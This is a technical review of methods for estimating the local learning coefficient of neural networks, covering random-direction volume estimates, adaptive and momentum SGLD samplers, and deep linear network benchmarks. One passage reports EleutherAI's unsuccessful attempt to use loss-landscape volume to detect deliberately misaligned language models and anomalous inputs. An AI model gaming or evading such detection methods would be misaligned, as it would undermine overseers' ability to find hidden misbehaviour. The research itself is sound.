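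The slope of log V against log ε should nevertheless give λ, and they did vary the cutoff. For Pythia, the slope was consistent with d/2, the value for an ordinary minimum, over a wide range of cutoffs. ConvNeXt gave a similar result for cutoffs between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻². At 10⁻⁶ the bisection failed because of limited numerical precision, and at very high cutoffs the preconditioner made the estimates worse. Published LLC estimates for neural networks are lower than d/2.

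Scherlis and Belrose offer two possible explanations, neither of them convincing. The first is that the KL divergence may be less degenerate than the training loss. But any parameter change that preserves the predictions also leaves the KL divergence at zero, so symmetries such as the rescaling of ReLU units remain. If the network at w* reproduces the true distribution, the KL divergence and the excess loss are the same function. The second is that the Gaussian measure limits the contribution of flat directions. If anything, this would lower the slope, because the measure gives a completely flat direction the same finite width at every cutoff, so that direction adds nothing to the exponent.

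They propose testing the second explanation by replacing the Gaussian measure with a quadratic term in the cost. But a quadratic term centred on w* would make every direction non-degenerate, so the slope at small cutoffs would be d/2 for any network.

The paper doesn't consider a simpler explanation. Along a fixed direction u, the loss near w* rises by r²/2 times the curvature in that direction. If at least one direction has positive curvature, a random u almost certainly has some component along it. The distance is then proportional to √ε at small cutoffs, and r^d to ε^(d/2). Any finite set of random directions therefore gives a slope of d/2, however degenerate the minimum is. For the earlier minimum with ten quadratic directions, one quartic and a hundred constant, λ = 5.25, but the slope from random directions would be 55.5.

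### Two small examples

A two-parameter example, which does not come from any of the papers, is enough to show the problem. The loss is w₁²w₂², and the lines are anchored at (1, 0), a point on one arm of the cross of minima. Near this point the loss is quadratic in w₂ and flat along w₁, so λ = ½. The region is a disc of radius ½ around the anchor, which keeps it away from the centre of the cross. Within the disc, the loss is below ε where |w₂| ≤ √ε/w₁, a thin strip with an area of about 2 ln 3 · √ε, or 2.2√ε. The line segment from (1, 0) to any point in the strip stays inside the strip, so the star-domain restriction excludes none of it.

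Along a ray at angle θ to the w₁ axis, the loss reaches ε at a distance of about √ε/|sin θ|. For eight evenly spaced rays starting at 22.5°, the average of 1/sin²θ is 4, so the estimated area is 4πε.

| Cutoff ε | True area | Estimate from eight lines | True area divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.022 | 0.0013 | 17 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0022 | 0.000013 | 170 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00022 | 0.00000013 | 1,700 |

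The true area has slope ½, but the estimate has slope 1, which is d/2. Nearly all the missing area lies along directions within an angle of order √ε of the w₁ axis. As the cutoff falls, this range of angles narrows, and eventually it contains none of the lines in any fixed set.

In two dimensions, one can draw more lines. A fraction of about 1.7√ε of all directions reaches the edge of the disc, so 3,000 random lines would roughly follow the correct slope down to ε ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁸. With more quadratic directions, this fraction shrinks much faster as ε falls. If the remaining directions are flat, it is proportional to ε^λ, so at λ = 5, reducing ε by a factor of a million would require 10³⁰ times as many lines.

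A fixed preconditioner P only delays the failure to smaller ε, because P would have to stretch the flat direction relative to the steep one in proportion to 1/√ε to keep the strip round as ε falls. One could choose a new P at each cutoff, but it would have to match the region's long directions accurately, and the full Hessian's result on the 4,810-parameter network suggests this is difficult.

A curved valley causes another error, even with infinitely many lines. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) calculate the exact star-domain area for a model whose output depends only on the product w₁w₂. The minima form the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1. With squared error, the excess loss is at most ε = s² when the product differs from 1 by at most s. Within a fixed distance of the anchor, this region has a width proportional to s, so its area is proportional to ε^(1/2) and λ = ½.

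However, a straight line leaves a curved valley. The valley bends away from its tangent by an amount proportional to the square of the distance, so a line stays inside for a distance of only about √s. The area that straight lines can reach, the star domain, is therefore proportional to s^(3/2), or ε^(3/4). Fan and colleagues' formula agrees, reducing to about 7.8 s^(3/2) when s is small. The correct slope is ½, but the star domain gives ¾ and any fixed set of lines gives 1.

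Fan and colleagues used the formula to show that the area stays the same when one multiplies w₁ by a factor and divides w₂ by it. They were unsure whether this holds in larger models. In general it doesn't, because the rescaling changes volumes unless it multiplies as many parameters as it divides. In one of their networks, each first-layer ReLU unit has 785 incoming parameters and 128 outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming parameters of one such unit and halving its outgoing weights would multiply the volume by 2^657, or about 10^198.

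### Checking the volumes with SGLD

Scherlis and Belrose suggest two ways to use SGLD. A chain could propose directions along which the distance is more likely to be long, or thermodynamic integration over a series of SGLD runs could replace the lines entirely and give the volume. They expect the second approach to be much slower but potentially more accurate, so it could serve as a reference for the faster method.

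Such a check would also settle the question about the slope. Each run gives the average KL divergence at one temperature, and multiplying that average by nβ gives an estimate of λ for the KL cost. If these estimates were well below d/2 while the random directions still gave d/2, the error would come from measuring along random lines. The SGLD runs would need to be accurate, because errors from their step size and penalty would also affect the volume.

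Scherlis and Belrose's research group, EleutherAI, includes a package for this purpose, palamedes, in its *Tyche* code (2024). In April 2025 the documentation still described palamedes as unfinished and warned that the fast estimator can lead to "dramatic underestimates".

### Later uses

In November 2025, Fan and colleagues used random directions to study how the amount of training data affects volume. They trained networks on datasets of different sizes, then measured each network's volume using the training loss on a small dataset, usually with a cutoff of 0.1 and 500 directions. They scaled the perturbations to the size of the weights in each layer or filter, a common way to reduce the effect of rescaling.

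On the image datasets, networks trained on more data had smaller volumes than those trained on the small dataset, yet generalized much better. A large volume therefore doesn't always indicate good generalization. But adding wrongly labelled examples usually reduced the volume even more, as in the earlier poisoning experiments. On modular arithmetic, where grokking occurs, the volume fell steadily during training while test accuracy first stayed flat and then rose.

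The grokking result does not refute the account of Cullen and colleagues, in which the generalizing solution has the lower λ, although the two seem to conflict. A region can have a smaller volume at one cutoff and still have a lower λ. Distances along random directions also mostly measure average curvature, which needn't change in the same direction as the volume or λ.

Fan and colleagues know that the estimates are too low and that the longest line determines each of them. They argue that the relative volumes are still reliable because the differences are so large, and they found the same trends with 50 directions and with lower cutoffs. These checks can't rule out an error that all the measurements share. For example, the earlier minimum, with half its curvatures at 1 and half at 0.01, has an average curvature of 0.505. Random directions would rank a minimum where every curvature is 0.5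 as slightly larger, because its average is slightly lower. With a million parameters, the earlier minimum is actually larger by about 350,000 orders of magnitude.

EleutherAI also tested whether volumes could predict how networks learn. Larger weights and extra layers did not lead to smaller volumes in randomly initialized networks, although the group had expected them to. Networks with ReLU and GELU units had similar volumes when trained on modular addition, but more of the GELU networks grokked.

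EleutherAI also tried to use the volume to detect misaligned models and anomalous inputs. The volume did poorly at separating deliberately misaligned language models from normal ones. For anomalous inputs, the group scored each method by how often it ranked an anomalous example above a normal one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Treating a small volume as a sign of an anomaly scored 0.38, and a method that compared the distances along a fixed set of directions scored 0.57. The best method based on the network's internal activations scored 0.76. EleutherAI then said it had no plans to continue this research.

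## Preconditioned, adaptive and momentum versions of SGLD, 2014 to 2026

Random lines from w* almost never follow the directions around a minimum in which the loss rises slowly. A Langevin chain does move along these directions, but plain SGLD is so slow that a run can end long before the loss has settled. Since 2014, researchers have sped it up by giving each parameter its own step size or by adding momentum. They mostly wanted to improve the predictions of Bayesian neural networks, and LLC researchers adopted the samplers later.

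### How long a soft direction takes

In a direction where the penalized posterior has curvature k = nβh + γ, each Langevin step multiplies the displacement from w* by 1 − ηk/2. The chain forgets its starting point after about 2/(ηk) steps. The loss depends on the squared displacement, so it settles twice as fast. If the chain starts at w*, the direction's contribution to λ̂ after t steps is about

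(s/2)(1 − e^(−ηkt)),

where s/2 is the contribution at equilibrium.

The stiffest direction limits the step size η. With full gradients, ηk = 0.2 in that direction inflates its contribution by 5%. A direction 10,000 times softer has ηk = 0.00002, so the chain needs about 100,000 steps to lose most of its dependence on where it started, and the loss needs about 50,000 to get most of the way to equilibrium. Averaging over only the last tenth of a 50,000-step run would capture 61% of that direction's contribution, and only 9% for a direction 100,000 times softer than the stiffest.

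Minibatch noise usually lowers the limit further. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model fits the data distribution, the variance of single-example gradients along a direction is about h. Batches of b examples then inflate the contribution by a further ηk·nβ/(4b). With a million examples and batches of 500, keeping this inflation to 5% requires ηk ≈ 0.0014, which makes all the times above about 140 times longer.

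*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* recommends lengthening the chain until the loss stops rising, and warns that even a slow upward drift can indicate a serious underestimate. But the drift may be too slow to notice. If half the directions are stiff and the other half are 100,000 times softer, the average excess loss rises by only 0.8% during the last tenth of the run above, even though the estimate is 45% too low.

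The paper's settings show how the problem grows with scale. For deep linear networks with about a thousand parameters, it used η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10,000 steps. For networks with about 100 million parameters, stability required η = 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the chains ran for 50,000 steps. The product of step size and step count, which determines how soft a direction the chain can explore, fell by a factor of five. In the largest networks, the chain could get most of the way to equilibrium only along directions with a curvature of at least about h = 0.014. The penalty, with γ = 1, suppresses only directions with a curvature below about h = 0.000014. For directions with curvatures between these two values, the length of the chain limits the estimate more than the penalty does.

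### A fixed preconditioner

Write ĝ = nβ∇L_b(w) + γ(w − w*) for the full force on the chain, and let z be a fresh vector of standard Gaussian numbers at each step. SGLD with a fixed diagonal preconditioner G, one positive number per parameter, is

w ← w − (η/2) G ĝ + √(ηG) z.

Plain SGLD is the case G = 1. In a quadratic direction along one parameter's axis, the equilibrium variance is (1/k)/(1 − ηGk/4). G changes the speed and the step-size error but cancels from the leading term, so the chain still samples the same posterior. G cancels only because it appears in both the force and the noise. Without G in the noise, the variance would be about 1/(Gk), and the estimate would depend on the preconditioner.

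The best choice is G = 1/k, which makes every direction settle at the same rate. However, a diagonal G can only rescale each parameter separately. Suppose the loss has curvature 10,000 along w₁ + w₂ and curvature 1 along w₁ − w₂. Both parameters have the same diagonal curvature, 5,000.5, so a preconditioner based on it gives them equal step sizes and leaves the ratio of the two curvatures at 10,000.

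### Rescaling a ReLU network

Furman and Lau used a fixed preconditioner to test whether the estimate depends on a network's parameterization. They applied the rescaling described earlier to small ReLU networks, dividing a layer's incoming weights by α and multiplying its outgoing weights by α. This multiplies the curvature in the incoming weights by α² and in the outgoing weights by 1/α², but leaves λ unchanged. They varied α over eight orders of magnitude and set the preconditioner G by hand to compensate for the change in curvature. The estimates stayed constant within statistical error.

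The paper gives the preconditioner as α² for the incoming weights and 1/α² for the outgoing ones, which is backwards for this rescaling. Using these values would make the chain 10,000 times less stable at α = 10, so the code presumably used the inverse.

With the correct G, the result is close to guaranteed, because given the same random numbers and no penalty, the rescaled chain visits the same functions as the original in the same order. The test therefore shows that a suitable preconditioner removes the problem, but not that a sampler could find one. Furman and Lau note that in practice the sampler would have to learn the preconditioner. They report no run without preconditioning, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

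The penalty is not invariant either. At α = 100, a penalty of γ = 1 on the rescaled weights is equivalent to γ = 10,000 on the original outgoing weights and γ = 0.0001 on the incoming ones. The estimates didn't change, so the penalty either had almost no effect in these runs or was rescaled along with the weights.

### RMSProp-SGLD

Li, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks*, took a preconditioner from RMSProp, an optimizer that divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size. With g = ∇L_b(w), each step is

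v ← ρv + (1 − ρ)g²,
G = 1/(√v + a),
w ← w − (η/2) G ĝ + √(ηG) z.

The running average v covers about the last 1/(1 − ρ) steps, or 100 at the default ρ = 0.99. The constant a, 10⁻⁵ by default, prevents division by zero.

For example, the loss w₁²/2 + 0.01w₂²/2 has its minimum at w* = (0, 0). With nβ = 10,000 and γ = 1, the posterior curvatures are 10,001 and 101. The chain is at (0.01, 0.1), about one standard deviation from the minimum in each direction, with v = (10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶) and η = 2 × 10⁻⁷. A minibatch gives the gradient (0.02, 0.001), whose first component is twice the true value.

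1. The running average becomes v = (1.03 × 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶).
2. The preconditioner is G = (98.4, 990), so the soft parameter gets a step size ten times as large.
3. The force moves the parameters by (−0.0020, −0.0010).
4. The noise has standard deviations (0.0044, 0.0141). If the random draws are 0.5 and −1, it adds (0.0022, −0.0141).
5. The new position is (0.0102, 0.0849).

At this G, the loss in the soft direction settles in about 50 steps. Plain SGLD would take about 500 if it moved equally fast in the stiff direction.

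The example also shows a limit of the method, because the curvatures differ by a factor of 99 but the step sizes differ by a factor of only 10. RMSProp equalizes gradient sizes, though Li and colleagues describe preconditioning as equalizing curvature. Gradient size is typically proportional to √h near a quadratic minimum, so RMSProp reduces a curvature ratio of 10,000 to 100 instead of 1.

For the same reason, RMSProp would undo only part of the ReLU rescaling. A rescaling that multiplies the incoming weights' curvature by α² multiplies their gradients by α, so RMSProp divides their step size by α, when full compensation requires dividing it by α². At α = 100, the rescaling changes the ratio between incoming and outgoing curvatures by a factor of 10⁸, and after preconditioning the ratio still changes by a factor of 10⁴.

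Li and colleagues first tested the sampler on a two-dimensional Gaussian with variances of 0.16 and 1, so the curvatures differ by a factor of only 6.25. With 200,000 samples, it estimated the covariance more accurately than plain SGLD and needed fewer steps to produce a nearly independent sample, especially at large step sizes.

### The missing correction term

A fixed G leaves the posterior unchanged, but RMSProp's G changes as the chain moves. Where G is large, the noise is strong and the chain leaves quickly. Where G is small, the chain lingers. To cancel this effect, each step must also move parameter i by

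(η/2) ∂G_i/∂w_i.

(For a preconditioner that isn't diagonal, the correction sums the derivatives along each row of the matrix.) Without the correction, a one-parameter chain with small steps samples a density proportional to the posterior divided by G, instead of the posterior.

Li and colleagues propose dropping the correction term to save computation and draw more samples in the same time. They bound the extra mean squared error by a constant times (1 − ρ)²/ρ³, a factor of about 0.0001 at ρ = 0.99. Hitchcock and Hoogland's pseudocode for RMSProp-SGLD also omits the correction term.

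The bound offers limited reassurance. It has the form one gets by differentiating only the newest squared gradient, which has weight 1 − ρ, and treating the rest of v as fixed. But when a chain takes thousands of steps to cross a soft direction, the last 100 gradients are all computed at nearly the same position. The whole running average then depends on the current position, and a smaller η strengthens that dependence. The proof also assumes bounded gradients, but the gradients of a deep linear network with two or more layers are unbounded.

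In the extreme case of full gradients, a single parameter and negligible a, the mean-loss estimate of λ contains no information about the shape of the minimum. G is then close to 1/|L′(w)|, so the chain samples a density proportional to |L′(w)| exp(−nβL(w)). Changing variables to t = nβL(w) turns this density into e^(−t), which has mean 1. The estimate is therefore 1 for w², w⁴ and every other even power, although the true values are ½, ¼ and so on.

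Minibatch noise can greatly reduce the bias. In an ordinary quadratic direction, with a million examples and batches of 500, noise makes up more than 99% of the average squared gradient. G then hardly depends on position, and omitting the term raises the estimate by only about 0.7%.

In some degenerate models, however, the gradient noise depends on position. In the earlier model that learns a Gaussian mean written as the square of a parameter, the noise is proportional to the parameter. A slow chain without the correction would estimate λ as ½ when its true value is ¼. Deep linear networks are a more favourable case because their output is linear in each weight matrix. The gradient noise for one layer therefore depends mainly on the other layers, and the correction term for that part of G is zero. A sampler that works well on these networks could still have a large bias on others.

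One could avoid the problem by letting v adapt early in the run and then freezing it. G would be constant from then on, so no correction would be needed.

### Adam-like SGLD

The Adam optimizer also averages the gradients themselves. An Adam-like SGLD, which Hitchcock and Hoogland base on a 2020 proposal by Kim, Song and Liang, keeps RMSProp's v and adds

ḡ ← ρ₁ḡ + (1 − ρ₁)g,
w ← w − (η/2) G [nβḡ + γ(w − w*)] + √(ηG) z.

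Like Adam, it divides v and ḡ by factors that correct for their starting values.

The averaging smooths the steps but doesn't remove the effect of minibatch noise, because each noisy gradient still moves the chain by its full amount, spread over roughly ten steps at the usual ρ₁ of 0.9.

The averaged gradient is also out of date, so the chain overshoots before the force pulls it back. In an exact calculation for a quadratic direction with full gradients, the resulting variance at ηGk = 0.2 is 95% too high with ρ₁ = 0.9 and 5% too high with no averaging. Reducing ηGk to 0.02 lowers the error with ρ₁ = 0.9 to about 10%. To match the accuracy of RMSProp-SGLD, the Adam-like version therefore needs steps about 19 times smaller.

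### Momentum and friction

Stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), which Chen, Fox and Guestrin introduced in 2014, gives the chain a momentum p. Unlike exact HMC, it has no accept-or-reject test. Friction removes energy from the chain, and noise puts it back:

p ← (1 − f)p − ηĝ + √(2fη) z,
w ← w + p.

The friction f is between 0 and 1. At f = 1 the chain keeps no momentum, and the update is plain SGLD with a step size of 2η.

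With full gradients, SGHMC's variance in a quadratic direction is (1/k)/(1 − ηk/(4 − 2f)), which at low friction is almost the same as SGLD's with the same η. In a very soft direction, the effect of the starting point fades after about f/(ηk) steps, compared with 2/(ηk) for SGLD. In the direction where SGLD took 100,000 steps, SGHMC takes 5,000 at f = 0.1 and a few hundred at f = 0.009, which is close to the best value for this direction.

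Low friction has the disadvantage of amplifying minibatch noise. For a given η, the noise inflates the variance by 2/f times as much as in SGLD, and 2/f is also the speed advantage in very soft directions. If minibatch noise adds 5% to the variance in SGLD, it adds about 100% in SGHMC with f = 0.1. Reducing η compensates for this but cancels the gain in speed. Momentum therefore helps much more when stiffness limits the step size, as with very large batches, than when minibatch noise limits it. Preconditioning can help in both cases, because it shrinks the steps only for the parameters that need it.

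The table compares the samplers on two directions whose curvatures differ by a factor of 10,000. With full gradients, each step size gives about 5% error in the stiff direction. The last column gives the inflation that minibatch noise would add there, relative to plain SGLD. The figures come from the formulas above and leave out any bias from the missing correction term.

| Sampler | Steps for the loss in the soft direction to settle | Inflation from minibatch noise, relative to plain SGLD |
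|---|---|---|
| Plain SGLD | 50,000 | 1 |
| Fixed preconditioner, G = 1/k | 5 | 1 |
| RMSProp-SGLD | 500 | 1 |
| Adam-like SGLD, ρ₁ = 0.9 | 9,500 | 0.05 |
| SGHMC, f = 0.1 | 2,500 | 20 |

### A thermostat for the noise

The stochastic-gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat (SGNHT), which Ding and colleagues introduced in 2014, adjusts the friction to absorb minibatch noise of unknown size. It injects noise at a fixed level f₀ and lets f change:

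p ← (1 − f)p − ηĝ + √(2f₀η) z,
w ← w + p,
f ← f + ‖p‖²/d − η.

At the correct temperature, each component of p has variance of about η. If minibatch noise heats the chain, ‖p‖²/d rises above η and the friction f increases until the excess disappears. All parameters share one value of f, so the thermostat corrects only the average temperature. Directions with more noise than average stay too hot, and the others become too cold.

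At the step sizes that large networks require, the thermostat may also adapt too slowly to have much effect. With η = 2 × 10⁻⁸, batches of 500, a million examples and gradients whose standard deviation across examples is 1, friction that starts at f = 0.1 should rise to about 0.2. But it increases by only about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per step, so it would be 0.101 after 50,000 steps and would take millions of steps to reach 0.2. Over a typical run, SGNHT would behave almost exactly like SGHMC with friction fixed at the same initial value.

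The pseudocode in Hitchcock and Hoogland halves the force in both samplers but keeps the noise at full strength. This is equivalent to sampling at half the intended β and γ, which doubles the mean-loss estimate at equilibrium. For SGNHT, the pseudocode also has ‖p‖/d instead of ‖p‖²/d and ties the injected noise to the changing friction, so the excess heat would never fully disappear. These may be misprints that don't affect the code.

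### What researchers used in 2026

Applied work has used RMSProp-SGLD more than any other adaptive sampler. Hitchcock and Hoogland judged it the most effective of the five samplers they tested on deep linear networks. The table gives the settings of two 2026 studies that used it and, for comparison, those of the earlier plain SGLD runs on the largest deep linear networks. The last column is γ/(nβ), the curvature at which the penalty halves a direction's contribution to λ̂.

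| Network | Sampler | nβ | γ | η | Steps per chain | Half-contribution curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear, 100 million parameters | Plain SGLD | 72,000 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 0.000014 |
| Gridworld agent | RMSProp-SGLD | 1,000 | 200 | 10⁻⁶ | 6,000 | 0.2 |
| Reward model, 9 billion parameters | RMSProp-SGLD | 300 | 50,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 | 167 |

The gridworld agent comes from *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. A convolutional network learns to move a mouse to a piece of cheese, and the loss is the regret, which is the gap between the agent's expected return and the best possible one. The policy improved in stages, and the LLC estimate jumped at each transition. Across 25 training runs, the estimate averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

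The study ran five chains per estimate instead of the usual four because the average regret varies more between chains than a supervised loss does. It also describes three ways in which tuning can go wrong:

- With a weak penalty, a large nβ and a small step size, the sampler trains the agent further and finds policies better than w*.
- With a weak penalty, a small nβ and a large step size, it drifts to policies no better than a generic one. Regret has an upper limit, so the average then says little about w*.
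- With a strong penalty and a small nβ, the excess regret is so small that noise hides it.

The third-stage estimates may have a mild form of the second problem. At nβ = 1,000, an estimate of 329 means that the sampled policies have an average regret 0.33 higher than the trained policy's. That difference is more than a third of the best possible return in this environment, which is about 0.86, and the volume law may not hold that far from the minimum. The increase from stage to stage is still informative, but the values may not be accurate estimates of λ.

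In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) sampled around a reward model, a network that scores chatbot responses according to human preferences. They wanted to make the model less biased toward long, heavily formatted answers. They used the samples to estimate covariances between losses, which predict how giving a training example more weight would change the model. This did not require λ. They ran four chains with batches of 16 and kept every 30th state.

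They used RMSProp-SGLD, but their settings make it nearly the same as plain SGLD. They set the constant a to 0.1, which is 10,000 times the default of Li and colleagues. In a model with nine billion parameters, a typical gradient component reaches 0.1 only if the full gradient's norm is about 9,500, which would be extraordinary for a trained model. For almost every parameter, G is therefore close to 1/a = 10, which amounts to plain SGLD with a step size of about 10⁻⁶. The steps are smaller for roughly the first 460 of each chain's 3,000, because the running average starts at 1.

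Such a short chain can settle because the penalty is strong. A weight with no effect on the loss reaches its equilibrium spread of about 0.0045 within a few dozen steps. But an LLC estimate at these settings would leave out most of the contribution from any direction with curvature well below 167.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* found that in the language model Pythia-1B, a penalty strong enough to keep SGLD near w* left the loss with almost no influence. Preconditioning cannot solve this problem. With a fixed preconditioner, the chain would reach the same equilibrium faster, so the softest weights would probably move even farther in the same number of steps.

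The study changes the target distribution instead. It perturbs one attention head or one block of ordinary layers at a time, measures each displacement relative to the typical weight in the same tensor, and keeps only perturbations that preserve the model's predictions. Like Scherlis and Belrose, it replaces the training loss with the KL divergence from the original predictions. For the quadratic part of the loss, it computes the curvatures directly and adds up the contributions s/2, so it doesn't have to wait for a chain to equilibrate along soft (low-curvature) directions. It needs samples only for the part of the loss that the curvatures don't capture.

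## Five stochastic-gradient samplers compared on deep linear networks, 2024 to 2026

Formulas for quadratic directions predict how the samplers should rank, but the loss of a real network also has valleys that curve and cross. Testing samplers on such valleys requires a large network whose LLC is known exactly, and so far only deep linear networks qualify. A deep linear network multiplies its input by N weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinearity between them, so a single matrix could compute the same function. Its minima are degenerate because many combinations of matrices have the same product. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of these networks in 2024. Researchers first used it to test plain SGLD, then to compare SGLD with four alternatives.

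### Exact answers from counting dimensions

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) showed in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* that Aoyagi's complicated formula for the learning coefficient simplifies to half the codimension of the set of perfect solutions. The codimension is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the largest piece of that set. In other models, half the codimension is only an upper bound. For the loss w⁴, the solution set is a single point on a line, so the bound is ½, but λ = ¼. Deep linear networks attain the bound, so Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call them "mildly singular".

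The smallest interesting case has two 2×2 matrices, A followed by B, and the correct output is always zero. There are eight parameters, and the loss is essentially the sum of the squared entries of BA. The solutions form three pieces:

- A = 0 and B is arbitrary. This fixes four parameters, so the codimension is 4.
- B = 0 and A is arbitrary, which also has codimension 4.
- Neither matrix has rank above 1, and B cancels whatever A produces. Each rank-1 matrix has three degrees of freedom and the cancellation removes one, which leaves five dimensions and a codimension of 3.

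The learning coefficient is therefore 3/2, while a parameter count would give 4. The LLC is 3/2 at A = B = 0, where all three pieces meet, but 2 at a point where A = 0 and B is invertible. Near such a point, all solutions have A = 0, and the loss is quadratic in the four entries of A.

The same reasoning works for N square matrices of width H whose product is zero. Each piece of the solution set corresponds to a way of dividing a total rank loss of H among the layers. If layer i loses rank e_i, the codimension is (H² + Σe_i²)/2. This is smallest when the layers share the loss equally, which gives

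λ = H²(N + 1)/(4N)

when N divides H.

| Layers, with H = 1,000 | Half the parameter count | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 375,000 |
| 10 | 5,000,000 | 275,000 |
| 20 | 10,000,000 | 262,500 |

Adding layers increases the number of parameters but lowers λ. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi also prove that the codimension doesn't depend on the order of the widths, which they found surprising. With a target of zero, networks with widths 2, 3, 2 and 2, 2, 3 both have λ = 2, although the first has 12 parameters and the second has 10.

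### Plain SGLD on up to 100 million parameters

In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau compared plain SGLD with Aoyagi's formula on hundreds of random networks. They chose each network's depth and widths at random, filled its matrices with Gaussian random numbers, and reduced each matrix to a random lower rank with 50% probability. They used the resulting parameters as w* and the network's own outputs as labels.

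| Approximate parameters | Layers | Widths | Examples | Networks in the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 100,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 1,000,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 1,000,000 | 54 |

The estimates followed the theoretical values across the whole range of sizes, and Lau and colleagues later included the same test in their own paper. Some chains diverged and produced no estimate. Furman and Lau also ran fewer networks when computing time was short, so the failure rate can't be calculated from the 54 in the last row.

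The test had two weaknesses. The labels had no noise, so minibatch noise nearly vanished close to w*, as it did in their comparison with MALA. Also, the reference value came from Aoyagi's formula, which gives the smallest LLC over all perfect solutions, while the chain measures the LLC at one random solution, which can be higher. Furman and Lau acknowledged this mismatch and expected the two values to be close.

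Suppose a network has two square layers of equal width H. If the procedure reduces the rank of exactly one matrix, which happens half the time, the other is invertible and the LLC is H²/2. Aoyagi's formula gives a value up to 25% lower, and about 8% lower on average over the possible ranks. The gap can be larger for a deep network. With 20 layers of width 1,000, one of them zero and the rest invertible, the LLC is 500,000 and the formula gives 262,500. A sampler that matched the formula at such a point would underestimate the LLC by almost half. Errors of 10% or 20% are also hard to see on logarithmic axes that cover several orders of magnitude.

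Furman and Lau also tracked the estimate during training. A deep linear network that starts from very small weights learns in steps, and its rank rises by about one at each step. They used networks with five inputs and five outputs. At each measurement, they relabelled the data with the current network's outputs so that its parameters fit the data perfectly. The estimate rose each time the training loss dropped, which they interpreted as the LLC reflecting the change in rank.

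The exact LLC, however, probably didn't change. For a network with five inputs, five outputs and at least nine units in each hidden layer, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's results give a learning coefficient of 12.5 at every rank from 0 to 5. The LLC is also 12.5 at both the most degenerate solutions and ordinary ones where every matrix has full rank. The chains had only 100 steps with η = 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 examples, so they could settle only in directions with a curvature above about h = 9. As the network learned, more directions passed that threshold and the estimate rose, which made it a good detector of rank but not a measurement of λ.

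### A benchmark with matching reference values

The first version of Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark, from 2025, used similar random solutions and the same formula, so it had the same mismatch. Their revised version uses two kinds of points for which the reference is exact.

*Special points* are the most degenerate solutions. All layers have the same width, and the target has a rank r of at most half that width. Every matrix starts with r ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the point lies where all the pieces of the solution set meet. Aoyagi's formula therefore gives the LLC at that point. Random changes of basis between the layers then mix the entries without changing the LLC.

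Hitchcock and Hoogland construct *generic points* by giving each matrix a random rank and shuffling its rows and columns before the changes of basis. Such a point may lie on only some of the pieces. They find those pieces by solving a series of integer optimization problems, then compute the LLC from the pieces' codimensions. The number of pieces grows so quickly that this method works only for networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. For special points, they could use networks of about 100,000 to 100 million parameters.

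The comparison covered plain SGLD, RMSProp-SGLD, Adam-like SGLD, SGHMC and SGNHT, all with the mean-loss estimator. In each size class, every sampler ran on 100 random problems at each of several step sizes. Each run used a million examples and a single chain of 50,000 steps, with minibatches of 500, γ = 1 and β = 1/log n. The estimate used only the last 5,000 steps. In the first version, 100 runs on the largest networks took about seven hours on an H100 GPU, and the whole set of experiments took about 1,000 hours.

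### Results at the most degenerate points

Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size. The samplers differed mainly in how easy that step size was to find and how often the chain failed at it.

RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-like SGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers, and their estimates varied less between networks for a given average error. With plain SGLD, the step sizes that gave an average error near zero also caused many runs to fail numerically. That average is hard to interpret because it excludes the networks whose chains failed, which are probably the stiffest ones.

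The two adaptive samplers had a clear advantage at 1 million and 10 million parameters. Their advantage was narrower at 100 million and less clear at 100,000, so the best sampler may depend on scale.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also measured how often the estimates put two networks in the right order, since many studies only need to know whether the LLC has gone up or down. The adaptive samplers again did better over a wider range of step sizes in the larger models. They ordered networks correctly even at step sizes too small for accurate estimates, which makes sense because estimates that are all 40% too low still rank the networks correctly.

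But this was an easy ranking task. In the first version, the largest networks had widths from 500 to 3,000, and λ grows roughly as the square of the width, so it could differ between two of them by a factor of about 36. During training, the LLC of a single network may change by only a few percent, and the errors can also change if the curvature does, as in Furman and Lau's experiment with rising rank.

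### Why an obvious failure is useful

When the step size was too large, RMSProp-SGLD failed abruptly. Its loss traces had large spikes, and its estimates were orders of magnitude above d/2, the maximum possible λ. Adam-like SGLD got worse gradually, with no obvious sign of this in its loss traces.

Hitchcock and Hoogland consider the abrupt failure an advantage. On a real network nobody knows the true LLC, so a researcher can increase the step size until RMSProp-SGLD fails and then lower it. With Adam-like SGLD, the same search could end at a step size that gives a smooth trace and an estimate that is far too high.

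The upper limit d/2 doesn't help much to detect these moderate errors. In a network with 20 equal layers and a target of zero, λ is only 2.6% of d/2, so an estimate could be 38 times too high without exceeding the limit. The warning is useful only if the estimate jumps almost straight from roughly correct to absurd. Watching for abrupt failures also doesn't detect step sizes that are too small, which produce smooth traces and low estimates.

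### A different ranking on small networks

The comparison of special and generic points, on networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, gave a different ranking.

| Sampler | Special points | Generic points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGLD | Too low, with more scatter | About as good as the momentum samplers |
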